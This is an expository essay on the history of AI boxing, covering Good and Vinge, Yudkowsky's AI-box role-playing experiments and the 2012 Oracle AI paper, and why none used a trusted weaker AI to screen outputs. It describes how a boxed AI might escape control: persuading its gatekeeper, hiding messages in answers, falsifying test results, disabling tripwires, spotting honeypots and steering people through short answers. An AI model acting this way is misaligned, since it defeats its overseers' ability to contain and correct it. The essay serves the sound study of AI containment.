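# Why classic AI boxing proposals had no trusted intermediate AI to screen outputs

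## What AI boxing was, and what a screening AI would do in it

AI boxing is a proposed safety measure for artificial intelligence that may be more capable than the people who build it. The developers run the system on an isolated computer, without internet access or control of machinery, and leave it one narrow channel for communication, such as a text terminal. A person reads the output and decides what to do with it. The developers hope this will let people use a possibly dangerous system, or at least study it, before they know whether its aims are acceptable.

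This arrangement could include a screening model, a second AI weaker than the boxed one that reads each message before any person sees it or acts on it. Most boxing proposals of the 2000s and early 2010s had no screening model and relied on people and simple mechanisms to control the channel. A few did use AIs to watch other AIs, including Stuart Armstrong's chain of AIs. Most proposals left out AI screening largely because many designers expected a seed AI, a program of limited intelligence that would improve itself repeatedly until it exceeded people. In that case, there might be no long period in which weaker but useful systems were available to read the messages.

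### The parts of a box

An AI box is any arrangement that limits what an AI can affect and communicate. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as names for the same thing. It also lists what the barriers have to stop: an AI that falsifies its own test results, manipulates researchers into thinking it safe, plants dormant copies of itself in device firmware, or breaks into computers on the internet. The paper starts from a theory that almost any goal, not just a malicious one, gives an advanced system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it achieve that goal.

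The gatekeeper is whoever reads the AI's output and decides what leaves the box. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk, reduce AI boxing to two questions: whether people can keep the AI from interacting with the world, and whether they can keep it from convincing them to let it out. The first is largely an engineering problem, while the second depends on how a person responds to the AI, even if they never let it out. A gatekeeper who keeps the box closed but follows the AI's advice has already let it affect the world.

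Many proposals put an oracle in the box. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Oracles suit boxing because isolation takes away much less of their usefulness than it does for an AI that has to drive a car or run a factory, which would lose most of its usefulness. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but the statistician I. J. Good wrote of "futuristic oracles" as early as 1962.

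An oracle that takes any question in ordinary language is very hard to build. Researchers call a task AI-complete if a machine able to do it could do any human intellectual task. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in the theory of computation, where an efficient method for one would yield an efficient method for a whole class. For decades, understanding natural language was usually listed as AI-complete. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had a similar intuition before the term existed. He thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect mechanical translation became possible, and he expected that to require a deep analysis of meaning.

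AI-completeness matters for the missing screening AI as much as for the oracle. A program that checks free-form prose for a hidden purpose has to understand the prose. If understanding prose is AI-complete, then the checker is itself a machine of human ability, and its builders need a reason to trust it, just as they do for the boxed system. On that view, "a weaker AI that can read" is almost a contradiction. Language models later showed that reading doesn't require general human ability, since they read and translated competently while still failing at many things people find easy.

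The last standard part is the tripwire, a mechanism that watches a running AI and shuts it down on signs of danger. A crude one might cut the power if a machine sends network traffic when it isn't supposed to. Bostrom recommended tripwires in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an AI with full control of its own hardware might bypass or remove them. They proposed building security boundaries inside the container to keep the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they are. Such a tripwire can work without interpreting what the AI writes. It responds to signs chosen in advance, so it may miss a harmful answer written in polite, relevant English.

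### Limiting what an AI can do, and shaping what it wants

Boxes and tripwires both restrict what an AI can do. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* page groups them with incentive schemes and with stunting, which means deliberately limiting a system's abilities. It contrasts all of these with motivation selection, which tries to restrict what the AI wants to do. Bostrom drew this distinction. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that either kind of method has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards its advantage over people may be too large for anyone to constrain it.

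An oracle in a box combines external constraints with safe internal design. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field's proposals, classifies confinement under the first and oracles under the second. Confinement, if it works, works regardless of the system's goals. But designers have to build in the oracle's disposition to answer questions and do nothing else, and they may get that wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted both ideas among the most promising for the medium term. For the long term they preferred other approaches, chiefly systems that learn human values and architectures modelled on people.

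Few advocates of boxing claimed more for it than that. Babcock and colleagues agreed with the critics that containment is no long-term solution, and defended it as a way to test systems while researchers work on better safety properties. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* argue that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, so a less careful developer's unconstrained system may overtake the controlled one. This is a fair objection to treating a box as the whole plan. It has less force against a box that gives researchers a few more months for testing, provided they use that time to test.

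### Good and Vinge

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo has noted that writers who quote the passage often omit this condition.

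Good's condition is strange in practice because it requires the machine to supply the instructions for controlling it. A gatekeeper would have more reason to doubt those instructions than any other message sent through a narrow channel, and less ability to check them. They are worth having only if the machine is already docile, so the condition depends mainly on the machine's aims. Good had made a similar point in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the important thing is to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

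Good considered the possibility of more than one machine, but he did not see a second as a check on the first. In his 1962 essay, he argued that there should eventually be only one oracle, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two would confer, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. The tone is playful (his guess for the date was 1978), and the passage should not be read as a worked-out position, but the control he had in mind was a human institution.

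In the second statement, from *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) rejected the whole idea of boxing. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was answering the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could surround superhuman devices with rules or physical confinement, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

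If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, one second for them is eleven and a half days for the prisoner, and it can scheme for five years in less than three minutes of their time. Vinge regarded this as the mild case. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and thought that a mind of a different quality would be a more profound matter.

Vinge's argument is an analogy that rests on several assumptions. It assumes that the masters leave the prisoner running while they think, although they could pause the prisoner between questions. It also assumes that speed can make up for a lack of information, but a prisoner who knows very little about the masters may not learn much more by thinking for a century. Finally, it includes only the prisoner and the masters. Vinge did not say who would do the examining that Drexler described, and nobody in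 the story reads the advice as fast as the prisoner writes it.

By 1993, Vinge had objected both to limiting what a machine can do and to shaping its behaviour from within through built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly less able than machines without them, and that human competition would then favour those machines.

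### A drug design, and who reads it first

Medicine was one of the fields where Good expected intelligent machines to bring the fastest progress. Suppose, for example, a chemist asks a boxed oracle for a compound that blocks one of a parasite's enzymes without harming the patient. The oracle returns a molecular structure, instructions for making it, and two pages of reasons why it should work.

In the usual classic arrangement, this output goes straight to a human gatekeeper, perhaps the chemist. A good chemist can judge whether the recipe is plausible and whether the structure resembles anything known to be toxic. But the chemist is badly placed to notice an effect that no chemist has ever seen, or to form an independent opinion after reading two pages by an author who may be more persuasive than any human.

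A weaker AI could sit between the oracle and the chemist, reading the question and the answer before the chemist sees any of the answer. The operators would tell it to look for steps in the recipe that don't help make the stated product, material nobody asked for, and passages that seem meant to influence the reader rather than solve the problem. They would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of report it might make. They might destroy the answer, send the chemist the structure without the prose, or pass everything on with the doubtful passages marked. The gatekeeper would still make the final decision, but would see the oracle's words only after the weaker AI had screened them, if at all.

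A simple mechanism cannot do this job. A program with a list of forbidden compounds catches only those compounds. Bostrom suggested running several slightly different oracles and having a simple mechanism show people an answer only if all of them agreed. This is cleverer, but the mechanism only compares answers and cannot judge whether they are good. The screening model has to follow an argument about enzymes and notice when it goes off topic. When the classic proposals were written, people thought this ability was AI-complete.

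The weaker screening model could not have designed the molecule, and it may be unable to predict what the molecule does to a human liver after ten years. The chemist would not know either. Finding out ordinarily takes slow laboratory and clinical testing, which the screening model does not replace. The model's benefit is that something other than the person the text might sway reads it first.

### Two grounds for trusting the reader

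Adding a second AI to guard against the first helps little if the second may also work against its operators. A model is called "trusted" when people rely on it not to work against its operators, either because it is too weak to deceive them or because somebody has shown that it is safe.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction in a more general setting. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One kind argues that the system is totally unable to cause one, and another that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. For much more powerful systems, the paper adds deference to credible AI advisers, which is close to what Good hoped for in 1965.

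Testers can more easily establish that a screening model is weak than that its goals are safe, because they can measure its abilities without knowing its goals. But a screening model that is weaker than the oracle may still be much cleverer than the chemist, in which case its weakness doesn't protect the chemist. It has to be too weak to mislead the people who rely on it without being caught. A model that meets this standard may be honest but useless. Less capable models are safer to use but also less likely to notice problems, and an oracle far more capable than the screening model could slip things past it as easily as past a person.

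Proof that the screening AI is safe would avoid that trade-off, because the screening AI could then be strong. But such proof requires knowledge of what an AI wants, and people proposed boxes largely because they lacked that knowledge. Developers who could show that a very capable screening AI was safe might apply the same method to the oracle and do without the box. A screening AI would be useful if the method worked on modest systems but failed on the strongest. Modest systems would have to exist first, and people would need time to examine them before the strong one arrived.

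## The AI-box experiments and the human gatekeeper

In 2002 no weaker AI could read an argument and judge it, so disagreements about boxing focused on the person at the terminal. Some of these debates took place on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. A common plan was to box a new AI and release it only after it had convinced its makers that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would fail because the makers were human, and he devised a role-playing game to show this.

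### The claim under test

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the list about his first two games and presented the dispute behind them as a dialogue. One speaker proposes the sealed box. The other concedes that it might hold an AI less intelligent than people, but expects a transhuman AI, one well beyond human ability, to persuade its keepers to let it out however good the hardware is. The first speaker cannot imagine anything an AI could say to persuade a keeper, who can always say no. The other then offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay $10 if the keeper does not let the AI out.

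Yudkowsky held that a transhuman mind could take over a human one through a text-only terminal. He called this a very strong claim, and no human player can test it directly. The game can test the opposing belief that nobody could talk a determined person into letting the AI out.

Michael Wiik, another contributor, thought the exercise ridiculous and asked what would stop the AI player from lying, even about accepting the rules. In a reply of 7 July 2002, headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky pointed out that only the gatekeeper can announce a release, so the AI player cannot win by cheating unless the gatekeeper goes along with it. He wrote that he wanted the game to show people they were wrong if they planned to hold an AI until it convinced them it was friendly and could not imagine it convincing them against their will.

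### The protocol

The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game, and noted that he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both.

Two people meet in a private text chat, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for an agreed minimum time. The gatekeeper may not turn away from the screen or arrange to destroy the AI's hardware the moment it argues for its freedom, but may otherwise resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. After the minimum time, the AI player can continue only while the gatekeeper is willing to listen.

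If the gatekeeper never releases the AI, the AI player pays a sum the two agreed on beforehand. The rules allow no other real money or advantage. The AI can promise anything inside the story, but the AI player may not bribe or threaten the gatekeeper player.

The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count. The AI also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts its blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or gives it a restricted internet connection, although a real AI could obviously use either to get loose. The game therefore tests a much narrower risk than a real box would face.

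Afterwards, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. When someone on the list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He expected readers of a transcript to decide that they would not have been convinced. He thought people would find it harder to believe this about themselves if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

### The results

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and released the AI. David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake. McFadzean knew how the first game had ended and was still sure nothing could persuade him. Yudkowsky told the list that the second game lasted about four hours, so McFadzean kept listening well after he was free to stop.

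People then began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into a release, so the gatekeepers, rather than Yudkowsky, now stood to lose money. He played three such games, after checking that the other players could afford to lose. By his own account he won the first and lost the next two, for a total of three releases in five games. He said he then stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

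Justin Corwin ran many more trials, 26 according to the *AI Boxing (Containment)* page on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety. He set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The page reports that both men secured their release on "many - but not all - occasions". This is good evidence that Yudkowsky was not the only person who could do it, but the page doesn't give Corwin's number of wins, so his success rate can't be calculated from it.

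Others have played since, including one AI player who had three wins and three losses by the end of 2013. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer describes releasing an AI played by someone called Ra. The two did not announce their game in advance, although the protocol recommends it, and they played for no money because $20 meant nothing to the gatekeeper. The engineer nonetheless reports having played to win, and came away with less faith in their own mental defences.

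### What a game between two people can show

The games are most useful for countering confident gatekeepers' assumption that no persuasive argument exists because they can't think of one. Russell and McFadzean made this assumption, then changed their minds within hours while talking to an ordinary human. One later gatekeeper won but still stopped believing that losing had been impossible.

If a person can sometimes persuade a determined gatekeeper to let them out, a machine that is better than any person at persuasion should succeed more often. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom drew this inference from the AI-box games in their 2012 paper on oracles. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the boxed machine is good at persuasion in particular. A system could be far better than any chemist at designing drugs and still know very little about people.

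In *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, a post to the list, Colin Hales (2002) called the scenario nice as a game but flawed as a real situation. He suggested that an AI that understood its jailer's beliefs and experience well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. He also thought that an AI raised in isolation would learn mainly isolation and deprivation, and that it was better to have it out of the box from the first day, learning niceness from contact with people. His first objection is stronger, because a real boxed AI would need some way to learn so much about its jailer. The game skips this problem because a human plays the AI.

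Yudkowsky's results are weak evidence of how often a gatekeeper would release an AI. Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases would fit a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The sample was far from random. For his early games, he accepted only people who advocated boxing and said that they could not imagine a transhuman AI persuading them. He thought the later gatekeepers were mostly just curious. In three of the five games, the gatekeeper had thousands of dollars to lose, and both of Yudkowsky's losses were among those three. This suggests that gatekeepers resist harder when the stakes are real, but chance alone would produce the same pattern three times in ten.

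The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had meant to be indifferent to the money and had wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. He continued to support boxing and expected it to work best on systems only modestly superhuman.

Hal Finney had noticed this problem in the first week. The results impressed him, but in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Finney, 2002) he asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that third parties question each gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm the commitment was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page as a recommendation. It would have helped, because under the secrecy rule outsiders know only the gatekeeper's earlier statement and the result. They cannot tell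 whether the gatekeeper's judgment failed or the gatekeeper found the story interesting and had nothing to lose by ending it.

The rules also make the game unlike a laboratory in ways that both hurt and help the AI player. A human AI player has a few hours, while a real AI might have years. But the AI player decides what is true in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to provide one, and both must treat it as real, whereas a laboratory could test it. Nobody can convert a win rate from the game into a failure rate for a real box, and Yudkowsky did not try to. He described his results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

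### Prisons, and why they are an imperfect model

In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample. Plenty of real prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few get out that way. A prisoner faces a system of guards and rules that can punish a disloyal guard and check each decision, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's experiment faces one person who has both the means and the authority to release it.

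Byzantine Laser explained that a guard on the cell block who wanted to free a prisoner would still have to get past the guard at the front door, who has less interest in that prisoner. Knowing this, the first guard is less likely to try. An AI project could copy this arrangement by giving control of its computers and outside connections to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another contributor observed that therapists talk to prisoners all the time but never have the keys to the cells.

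The 2023 essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* applies the same objection to Yudkowsky himself. It expresses doubt that he could talk a guard into freeing him from prison within a few hours, whatever his record in the game. The essay argues that the gatekeepers were poorly chosen, because people who have thought a great deal about strange AI scenarios and pride themselves on changing their minds when they hear a good argument may be the worst possible guards. It suggests using people whose training or selection has made them hard to persuade, such as prison guards or spies.

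Readers of the essay replied that an ordinary prisoner has very little to offer, and that a guard who frees one is almost certain to suffer for it. A powerful AI could offer far more. Another reader answered that an AI's guard might face arrest too, but that in the game the AI player can declare that no arrest will follow. This complaint about the game is fair, because the rules remove one of the things that keep real guards honest.

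The proposed remedy, a gatekeeper whom no argument can persuade, would prevent the release of a safe AI as well as a dangerous one. This conflicts with the plan that started the dispute, in which the developers would release the AI once it had convinced them that it was safe. If they want a decision based on evidence, they need a gatekeeper whom evidence can persuade, but false evidence may persuade that person too.

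A group would be harder to fool than one person, but perhaps not by much. Some participants in later discussions argued that a committee is only several minds of the same kind, so words that persuade one member may persuade the others. Its members would make correlated errors, meaning that they would err on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Dividing the keys among several people does work in prisons, which suggests that this objection is too strong when both sides are human. Nobody had comparable experience with a superhuman prisoner, and Arenamontanus conceded that we might never know whether our precautions were excessive, prudent or useless.

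The better reply to the prison objection is that developers want to use what a boxed AI produces, while society mostly wants its prisoners to stay where they are. One contributor to the Eclipse Phase thread remarked that developers who only wanted to contain the AI could store it on a hard drive and never run it. A contributor to SL4 had argued in 2001 that a boxed AI that gave only good answers would soon have many grateful people demanding its release, without controlling anyone's mind. Arenamontanus added that "freeing" the AI could mean using a connected computer to run a program the AI had written, or acting on advice that looked innocent. More guards do nothing about this, because somebody still has to judge the advice.

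Arenamontanus suggested sending the AI's answers to a different person from the one who asks the questions. This adds a second reader with some distance from the conversation, but that reader is also human.

### Why the game had no machine reader

Yudkowsky's rules did not allow the gatekeeper to use a screening program. The gatekeeper has to talk to the AI, so no program could intercept and withhold its messages. The single gatekeeper may ask the AI to refute "advice" from imaginary friends but may not consult real ones or make the AI address a committee. The AI player also supplies the result of every test, so if the gatekeeper claimed to be running the last message through a checking program, the AI player would write the program's report. This rule covers even an inspection of the AI's source code, on the assumption that an advanced AI could disguise its code.

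These rules suit a dispute about human resolve because they remove everything that might help or excuse the gatekeeper, leaving only the person's determination. Yudkowsky acknowledged on the list that people would keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, but he considered all of that "moot" if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. The inference works for any box in which a person reads the AI's words unaltered, since stronger physical containment doesn't make that person harder to persuade. It doesn't settle the case where something else reads the words first and may withhold them, and whether such a reader would be any harder to persuade is a separate question.

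Yudkowsky listed variants for other people to try, and most of them add people, such as a committee that must agree or a gatekeeper who has the physical means to free the AI but no right to do so. In one variant, the AI can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan horse, a gift that would let it escape, and a third party listens to the chat and decides whether this has happened. Like a screening model, this judge looks for hidden harm in the AI's answers, but the judge is a person who only rules on whether the gatekeeper has accepted a harmful one and cannot block messages.

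The July 2002 dialogue does include the concession that a box might hold an AI less intelligent than people. Such an AI is presented as easy to contain, and neither speaker considers using it as a guard.

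## The 2012 Oracle AI paper and its case against clever safeguards

*Thinking inside the box*, published in *Minds and Machines* in June 2012, explains why Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom decided against placing a second AI between a boxed AI and its users. It is the fullest of the classic treatments of boxing, and *Superintelligence 15*, the notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, names it as the main paper on oracles. Armstrong covered the same ground more briefly in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013).

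### The oracle they had in mind

"Thinking Inside the Box" assumed that the oracle would be at least as intelligent as a person. Programmers might write it directly, grow it from a seed AI, or breed it through artificial evolution. Nobody knew which method would work, so the paper looked for precautions that would suit almost any design.

These assumptions made it unlikely that designers would have a weaker AI able to read the oracle's outputs. A seed AI starts out weak, and artificial evolution leaves weaker ancestors behind, but these weaker versions may not be able to read. Programmers who write an intelligence directly may have nothing useful until the work is almost finished. In the companion paper, Armstrong advised designers always to assume that a useful oracle is considerably more intelligent than its programmers, and that naive tricks are therefore unlikely to work on it.

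Armstrong did imagine AIs working in groups, but only on the oracle's side. Once an AI has learned a skill, its operators can copy it as often as they like. Copies trained in different skills could form a "super-committee" that shares information much faster than any human committee, and no group of people could out-think it. Armstrong used this scenario and Yudkowsky's AI-box games to show how badly outmatched a gatekeeper would be.

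He still thought oracles were worth studying, because he expected a safe oracle to be much easier to build than a safe AI that acts for itself. Libertarians and communists would each have to give their own values to an AI built to act in the world, but they would agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately. An oracle's designers could therefore do without a full description of anyone's values, which would be very long. This is a good reason to prefer an oracle, although "accurately" is harder to define than it looks.

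### Experts, a simple watcher and an interpreter

A long technical answer might hide a message, perhaps for someone other than the person who asked. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom left the search for such messages to human experts. For the boxed oracle that designs a drug, an expert could identify which steps of the recipe serve no chemical purpose. But the experts have to read the answer, which exposes them to any passage that could sway a reader. Sending the gatekeeper their report instead of the answer would protect the gatekeeper, but not the experts.

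*Thinking inside the box* also discusses a simulated world, where an AI could act without affecting the real one. Someone or something must watch the simulation, and an AI that suspects it is being watched might use the simulation to communicate with the watcher. The paper's watcher is a "dumb" process, which can't be persuaded because it is too simple to follow arguments. That simplicity also prevents it from telling a good plan from a bad one unless the difference appears in something it can count, such as how many simulated people survive.

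The paper comes closest to a screening model in its discussion of an "interpreter AI", which would judge whether an answer in ordinary language is both true and fairly put. Operators would need one because if they reward accuracy alone, the answers may be useless. Asked what the chemist's new compound will do to a patient, the oracle could reply with the future position of every atom in the patient's body. The operators could instead reward answers that people find clear and convincing, but that would train the oracle to influence people, which is the ability they fear most.

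The argument against giving this job to a separate AI is that judging the answer requires understanding what its words mean to a human reader, which is AI-complete. The interpreter would therefore have to be a complex AI instead of a simple filter. It would bring risks of its own, so the operators would have two AIs to control.

Language models later undermined the step about AI-completeness, though in 2012 it was a normal assumption.

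Even if the other steps hold, the last is less secure than it looks. The argument establishes that an interpreter carries some risk, but not that it carries as much as the oracle. An interpreter at human level would be far easier to contain than an oracle well above it, and people have long experience of checking the work of minds about as clever as their own. The operators could also keep the interpreter in a box and reset it after every answer. This reply fails if the oracle is itself only about as clever as a person, which is the bottom of the range considered in the paper. An AI-complete interpreter would then be no weaker than the oracle, and the operators would gain very little by trusting one to check the other.

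*Superintelligence 15* quotes an older argument by Yudkowsky that supports the step from complexity to risk. He argued that a machine which only answers questions still needs goals, although people who propose oracles often suppose otherwise. It needs them to decide which knowledge to look for, how to sift it, and which reply to give. An interpreter would face similar choices. One participant in the reading group was puzzled by this way of thinking, because programmers had more trouble getting existing software to do anything than stopping it from doing something unrelated, and the participant didn't see why general AI should be so different. Neither view had much evidence at the time, because no existing program resembled the interpreter.

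### Walls and locks

The 2012 paper also makes a more general objection to clever safeguards, that a smarter precaution gives the oracle more to exploit. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong gave the example that an oracle could conceivably use a blinking light to hack a very advanced security lock, but an oracle without limbs could not kick down a wall.

The paper's physical precautions are measures whose effects engineers understand, and none of them depends on guessing the oracle's intentions. The operators might put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and fill the cage with inert gas or keep it under vacuum. They would give the oracle little or no control over moving parts, so that it could not start to build things. They might also surround the cage with explosives that a willing gatekeeper could detonate, and bury everything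 in a concrete bunker.

The principle is sound engineering because a complicated device can be in more states than its designers can check, and an intelligent opponent needs only one they missed. A screening model seems an especially bad case, because it takes its input directly from the machine it guards against, and its designers can't predict how it will respond to every possible text.

A wall works by letting nothing through, but an oracle is useless unless its answers get out. Something has to receive those answers, usually a person, who is more complicated than any lock and much harder to inspect. The argument for simple safeguards, which favours concrete over electronic locks, therefore also counts against human gatekeepers and gives no reason to prefer a human reader to a machine one.

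The harm from a defeated safeguard also depends on what the safeguard can do. An oracle that defeats the lock on its own door escapes, but one that deceives a screening model that can only withhold answers gets an answer to the gatekeeper, who would have received it anyway without the model. The gatekeeper is worse off only if the screening has made them careless or if the model has some other connection that the oracle can use.

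### How much twenty short answers can carry

The operators can let an oracle say very little instead of checking everything it says. Armstrong called this throttling the output and gave the example of an oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such an oracle would take much longer to persuade the operators to release it.

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a choice among n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits. An answer with three possible values therefore carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Twenty such answers carry at most about 32 bits, enough to identify one of the 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences.

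Computers commonly store a character of English text in eight bits, so 32 bits is four characters. Sending two pages of argument, or about 6,000 characters, would take about 30,000 three-way answers. Even if the oracle could compress its prose to one bit per character, it would need nearly 3,800. A gatekeeper who asks only twenty questions therefore can't receive an argument of that length.

If the operators allow more possible answers, the total rises quickly. Armstrong considered letting the oracle give a probability to three significant figures. That allows roughly a thousand values, or ten bits, so one such answer carries as much information as six three-way answers. He thought this might be acceptable because people who get a more exact answer have fewer follow-up questions.

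Restricting an oracle to a few bits of output limits how much it can explain, but people can still act on its answers with serious consequences. Suppose the chemist has a list of a million candidate compounds and asks whether the best one is in the first half, then repeats the question for whichever half remains. The oracle can choose the drug with twenty yes-or-no answers, without writing a sentence, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Armstrong acknowledged that throttling does not stop an oracle from steering people through the content of its answers.

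Throttling also leaves an interpreter little to do, since anyone can understand "yes". But the chemist loses the explanation, which might have shown an expert that something was wrong.

Armstrong listed further limits on what the oracle knows, in order of usefulness. The first was resetting the oracle after each run, which prevents some kinds of long-term planning. The second was running it on nested virtual machines, so that it faces several false levels of reality. He expected less from restricting its input, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question, and the people asking couldn't tell how much they had revealed.

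### Comparing several oracles

*Thinking inside the box* does use one AI as a check on another, by comparing several oracles, a method Bostrom also suggested in *Superintelligence*. The oracles have different source code and cannot communicate, so an oracle considering a lie has to expect that it will succeed only if all the others tell the same one. Armstrong thought that very different oracles would be unlikely to choose the same lie, especially if they had different motives and didn't know each other's, and so might have to tell the truth.

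Suppose the question has a numerical answer, and the operators would find a thousand false values equally plausible. Two lying oracles that choose among these at random will agree one time in a thousand, and three will agree one time in a million. This is strong protection, and it only requires a mechanism that checks whether the numbers are equal.

The protection almost disappears when the operators also limit the oracles to a short list of answers, because lying oracles then have fewer ways to contradict one another. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie about it will agree. With three possible answers there are two false ones, and two oracles that pick between them at random will agree half the time.

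Long answers cause the opposite problem. Two honest oracles would explain the same drug in different words, and a mechanism that compares the texts letter by letter would reject both. To recognise that two passages mean the same thing, a mechanism would have to understand them, which would make it an interpreter, and the paper had already ruled that out. Comparison works best for answers of intermediate length, such as a number or a chemical formula.

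The calculation also treats the lies as independent, but different source code doesn't ensure that they are. Oracles built by similar methods may make correlated errors, as language models did in later experiments. Two oracles with the same goal may also choose the same lie because it is the obvious one.

These oracles are all strong and equally capable of deceiving people, and the operators trust none of them. The operators hope to get the truth because the oracles can't coordinate, whereas a screening model would be useful because people have some separate reason to rely on it.

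### Checking a thousand answers

People can also check some of the answers themselves. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong proposed asking only questions that people could solve given enough time, and then testing perhaps a thousand of the answers exhaustively. The operators have to choose which answers to test at random, after the oracle has answered. If they prepare test questions in advance and the oracle recognises them, it may answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

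If all thousand answers are correct, the operators can say with 95 per cent confidence that the oracle's error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. An oracle that gives wrong answers at a rate p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of giving none in a random thousand, which is just under 5 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent. Medical researchers use the same reasoning for side effects and call it the rule of three: if none of n patients suffers the effect, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

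*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends the rule but warns that seeing no harm does not show that a treatment is harmless. It tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and the same question applies here. The limit of 0.3 per cent holds only if the checkers never miss a wrong answer. If they miss half, it doubles to 0.6 per cent. If a skilful liar can write answers that they always accept, their thousand checks provide no evidence about such answers.

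Armstrong wrote that the test would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness however many questions people asked. That is true of the error rate, but one bad answer may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose an oracle gives 100,000 answers and one is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 has a one in a hundred chance of including it, so the operators will almost certainly miss it. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down from 0.3 per cent to one in a million, they would have to check three million answers without finding a mistake, which people cannot do by hand when each check may take weeks.

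Armstrong had less faith in a trap he called a honeypot, something valuable that the oracle is ordered not to touch. Honeypots might expose a disobedient AI early in its development, but he considered them nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise such an obvious trap. They are therefore most informative about weak AIs. Armstrong did not suggest that an AI that passed such tests while weak could help guard a stronger one.

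He concluded that checks of this sort were probably too uncertain to rely on, and that people already had a good idea of how to restrict an oracle's abilities. He therefore expected only minor gains from more work on either, and thought researchers should concentrate on the oracle's motives. Anyone who agreed had little reason to spend years designing a better way to screen the oracle's output.

### Trust from the strong to the weak

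*Thinking inside the box* suggests that operators could ask the oracle to certify that weaker AIs are safe. People would then trust the weaker systems based on the stronger one's assessment. This is the reverse of screening, in which a weaker, trusted AI checks a stronger one's outputs.

Bostrom had suggested a similar use of oracles in December 2005, in a message to the SL4 list headed *Re: Passive AI*. He wrote that a wise asker could ask questions that make future steps safer. He granted that an unwise one might ask dangerous questions, but presumed that such a person would otherwise build an unsafe AI that acts on the world directly. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that transforms the world.

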